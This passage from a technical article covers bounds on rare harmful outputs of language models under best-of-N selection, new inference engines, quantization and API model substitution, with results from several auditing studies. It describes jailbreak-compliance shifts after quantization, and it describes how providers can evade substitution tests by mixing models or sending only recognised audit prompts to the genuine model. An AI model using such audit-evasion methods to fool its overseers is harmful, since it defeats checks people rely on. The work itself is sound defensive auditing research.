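and the boundary is the lowest of these lines at each point. The last term is the *hockeystick divergence*. With γ = 1 it is TV, and with γ = 1 + β it is the relaxed alignment penalty that Wu and colleagues used for networks. In the three-group example it vanishes at γ = 4, which gives the bound of 0.4% in the table. For rare failures the steep lines matter most, because they limit how many times as likely an event can become.

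The curve gives no improvement for the Wasserstein-1 distance. Adding a constant to a function changes neither its slope nor the gap between its source and target averages, so one can shift the function with the largest gap to have any source average α. Therefore, g(α) is at least α plus the full distance for every α. This argument fails if the functions must also stay between 0 and 1, since a shift can push them out of that range.

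### The best of N answers

For best-of-N selection the boundary has a formula. Let a be the probability that one answer is harmful. The selected answer can be harmful only if at least one of the N answers is, and all N are harmless with probability (1 − a)^N. So the harm rate after selection is at most

$$1 - (1-a)^N.$$

For a graded loss f between 0 and 1, the selected answer's loss is at most the largest of the N losses, which is at most 1 minus the product of 1 − f over the N answers. Because the draws are independent, averaging this bound gives the same formula.

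Kulynych and Asoodeh also derive this bound from the likelihood ratio. Let U be an answer's rank by reward, scaled to be uniform on [0, 1] under Q. An answer with rank U wins if the other N − 1 draws all rank lower, so its likelihood ratio is N·U^(N−1), which rises with the reward. Among detectors that flag a share α of answers under Q, the best one therefore flags those with the highest reward. It flags the winner unless all N draws fall below the cut, which happens with probability (1 − α)^N. So if the reward has no ties, no smaller bound holds for every loss. The worst case is a reward model that ranks every harmful answer above every harmless one.

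For an audited rate of 0.1%, the bounds are:

| N | Boundary | Audited rate plus TV |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 25.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 69.8% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 94.6% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 99.3% |

Analysts often start from the KL divergence instead, which is at most 1.40 for N = 10. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the gap by 0.84, which is looser than the bound of 0.70 from the exact TV.

The formula holds for each request, and because the curve is concave, it also holds for the average over requests. The average can be much lower than this upper bound. If one request in a thousand always draws a harmful answer and the others never do, the rate stays at 0.1% for every N. Selection reaches the lower bound, a^N, if the reward model always ranks harmless answers above harmful ones. Depending on the reward model, best-of-N selection can multiply the rate of a rare failure by up to N or almost eliminate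 the failure.

### A new inference engine

No such formula exists for a new engine or a quantized model, but the company can compute likelihood ratios because it has both versions. Kulynych and Asoodeh sample answers from the original model, compute the probability each version gives them, and sort the ratios of new to original probability from highest to lowest. The k-th point on the estimated curve is at k/n on the horizontal axis, and its height is the sum of the k largest ratios divided by the sum of all n. With four answers and ratios of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, an event with source probability 25% can reach 50% under the new version. The method doesn't require sampling answers from the new version or judging them.

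The test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. The original ran in the Hugging Face *transformers* library. The three alternatives ran on the engine vLLM, one unquantized, one with 8-bit weights and one with 4-bit weights. The requests were 200 harmful prompts from HarmBench, 200 from StrongREJECT and 100 from JailbreakBench. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each answer complied.

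The bounds were fairly narrow for the move to vLLM alone, staying within 5 percentage points of the original compliance rate on StrongREJECT. They were loose for the quantized versions, although the 4-bit version's actual rate on HarmBench came close to the lower bound. Kulynych and Asoodeh suggest treating a wide interval as a sign that the model needs a new audit. Bounds from the KL divergence were much less accurate.

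These estimates are not certificates, and the experiment does not reach rates as low as 0.1%. The proved error of the estimated curve is at most

$$\sqrt{2}\,B\,\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/n},$$

where B is the largest possible likelihood ratio and δ the failure probability. With B = 2, 200 answers and 95% confidence, that is 38 percentage points, and reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 30 million answers. Testing the new version directly is far cheaper for a single kind of harm, since 3,000 answers without a failure show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. The advantage of the curve is that it covers every possible score at once.

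B may also be large. If the new version makes each of 512 tokens (the word fragments that models write) 1% more likely, the ratio for the whole answer is about 163. The method also misses any answers that the original version never produces. If these make up 1% of the new version's answers, the estimated curve starts at 0, while the true one starts at 1%. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that B is finite.

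The vLLM result may not carry over to other engines. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on five engines with the same weights and settings. One model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics ranged from 61.9% on Ollama to 78.5% in the *transformers* library, with 78.3% on vLLM. The same model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts meant to bypass its safety training, varied by 8.9 points between engines. Pape et al. trace the differences to default settings, which users can correct, and to small numerical errors that grow as the model writes.

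**Greedy decoding.** The likelihood ratio doesn't help under *greedy decoding*, where the model always chooses the most probable next token. Each request then has one answer, so the TV between two versions is the share of requests whose answers differ. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small chat models with 8-bit copies, after forcing each reply to begin with eight tokens of a compliant answer. Only 8%, 35% and 7% of the replies matched token for token, so the TV was 92%, 65% and 93%. Yet the rates of harmful replies changed by no more than 1.2 percentage points. The boundary over all bounded functions is no better than TV here, because the new replies have infinite likelihood ratios. A useful bound would need a smaller class of test functions that are unaffected by changes in wording.

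Kaya did find real changes with 4-bit copies, and they went in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B continued a forced reply into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. Moving Llama's weights half as far as the 4-bit rounding did barely changed the model's average likelihood on harmless replies, but still lowered its compliance by 5.8 points. So a distance measured on harmless requests does not limit the change on harmful ones.

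The rate can also stay nearly the same while responses to individual requests change. *KV-cache quantization* rounds the intermediate results that a model stores while it writes. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused 65.3% of HarmBench requests before 4-bit rounding and 65.0% after it, but it complied with 5.3% of the requests it had previously refused. At 2 bits, the refusal rate fell to 34.7%.

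### Rare groups in synthetic census data

If the test class is small, the boundary can be estimated from samples when likelihood ratios are unavailable. For a range of values of γ, Kulynych and Asoodeh search F for the function with the largest difference between its average under P and γ times its average under Q. Each search gives one of the straight lines described above, and the lowest line at each point is the bound. Including γ = 1 ensures the bound is never worse than the IPM computed the same way.

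Their test concerns rare groups of people, not rare failures. An analyst with a synthetic copy of a census wants to know whether a small group is as common in the real population. The researchers trained a generator on about 300,000 records from California's 2018 census data, each with 12 yes-or-no features. They then compared 75,763 synthetic records with an equal number of real records that the generator had not seen. The test class was all groups that a decision tree of depth 3 can define, such as married white people over 60, which gave 2,042 groups with at least 10 records.

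For rare groups, the IPM's lower bound on the real share was always uninformative because subtracting the distance gave a negative number. The boundary gave positive lower bounds and much smaller upper bounds than the IPM. For the smallest group, the two methods' bounds differed by a factor of up to 500. Two other random splits of the data gave similar results. At γ = 2, the search found no group whose real share exceeded twice its synthetic share by as much as one record in 75,763. A group that makes up 0.1% of the synthetic data should therefore make up at most about 0.2% of the real population.

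That conclusion depends on how well the search finds the maximum. Standard decision-tree software picks one split at a time and doesn't guarantee the best tree, so it may miss a small group that is four times as common in the real data. The line for γ = 2 would then be too low and the bound false, whereas overestimating the maximum only makes the bound looser. IPM estimates have the same weakness, but it matters more here because the bound is meant to be precise about rare groups.

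An exact search is possible for some classes. Kulynych and Asoodeh use the same census data to certify a boundary for linear functions with non-negative weights, adding an allowance for sampling error to each line. The IPM for this class is 0.079. At 95% confidence, the certified bound is tighter than the IPM bound for averages below 0.15 or above 0.56. At the bottom of the range it still adds 0.039, mostly because of the sampling allowance, so a certificate based on 75,763 records from each distribution would turn a rate of 0.1% into a bound of about 4%.

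### Testing whether an API serves the model it names

Many companies use a language model through another company's *API*, an interface that returns answers without revealing the weights. The provider may have quantized or replaced the model. If the model is open-weight, the customer can run a reference copy but cannot compute the API's probabilities, and so cannot use the likelihood-ratio method.

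*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses MMD to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. Its kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. A kernel that counted only identical answers would detect any difference given enough samples, but in a small sample no two answers are identical. With 25 prompts, 10 answers to each and 50 tokens per answer, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a difference that exists) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. The table shows how much power varied between models. When the models were identical, the test falsely reported a difference about 5% of the time.

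| Model | Power against 4-bit copy | Power against 8-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% |

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested whether 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine providers matched Meta's weights. Eleven failed, and each audit cost at most a dollar. Some endpoints' output distributions were further from that of Meta's weights than a different model's would have been. Across endpoints, MMD explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy difference on a coding benchmark, so a failed test is only a rough guide to how much worse the answers are.

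The first reason a substitute model can pass the test and still be harmful is the kernel. Its test functions add up a weight for each token at each position, so the MMD depends only on how often each token appears in each position. Suppose a chatbot gives two-word advice on using bleach and ammonia. The original model says "never mix" half the time and "always ventilate" half the time, while a substitute says "always mix" half the time and "never ventilate" half the time. Each word is equally common in its position under both models, so the MMD is exactly 0, but the share of dangerous advice rises from 0 to 100%. Harmfulness therefore has an infinite multiplier in the basic inequality.

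Sample size also limits detection. If a provider's changes make an additional 0.4% of answers harmful, the harm rate rises fivefold, from 0.1% to 0.5%. Yet 37% of audits with 250 answers would include none of the additional harmful answers, so no kernel could reveal them.

A provider can also substitute a cheaper model for only part of the traffic. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that the MMD test usually detected 8-bit copies of smaller models about 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate. For larger models, the test detected substitution less often as the provider mixed in more answers from the genuine model. They point out that a provider could recognise audit prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

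Honest providers also choose different temperatures (how random the sampling is), add their own instructions or penalise repetition. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sets each test's threshold so that the test accepts such choices. With 200 requests, the MMD test then had zero power against a provider that used another model for 10% of them. A successor to the MMD test that checks how each API answer ranks among reference answers (*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, 2025) did no better.

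One method for detecting model substitution measures how unlikely each answer is under the reference model. It adjusts for a shift in temperature across the whole batch, then counts the answers that remain very unlikely. Its power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with at most 6.9% false alarms on 26 honest endpoints. But it almost never detected the same model's previous release when that release gave long answers through its developer's platform.

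*AgentProv* (2026) instead applies MMD to an agent's choices among a short list of tools. Exact matches are common on a short list, so a kernel that counts only exact matches is practical and can detect any difference in distribution, given enough samples. *DiFR* (2025) notes that tests like these check only that answers fit the reference distribution. Verification with a shared random seed can check the particular answers the provider returned.

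In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) test for harm directly. They score every answer for toxicity and compare the two models' distributions of scores, using an IPM whose test functions are small neural networks. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and, before each batch of prompts, uses a network trained on the earlier scores to bet on how the two models' scores will differ. If the true distance is within a chosen tolerance, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the tester can stop and report a change as soon as it reaches 20. When the researchers gradually removed the safety training from Llama-3 8B, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, with a false alarm rate below 5%.

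Because a score is a single number, this test avoids the blind spot of the token kernel. But as with the earlier tests of closeness, a pass may mean only that there were too few prompts. Among 2,000 answers, a harm rate of 0.1% produces about 2 harmful ones and a rate of 0.5% about 10, a difference large enough to detect most of the time. Among 250 answers, the expected numbers are 0.25 and 1.25, which are too small to tell the rates apart reliably.
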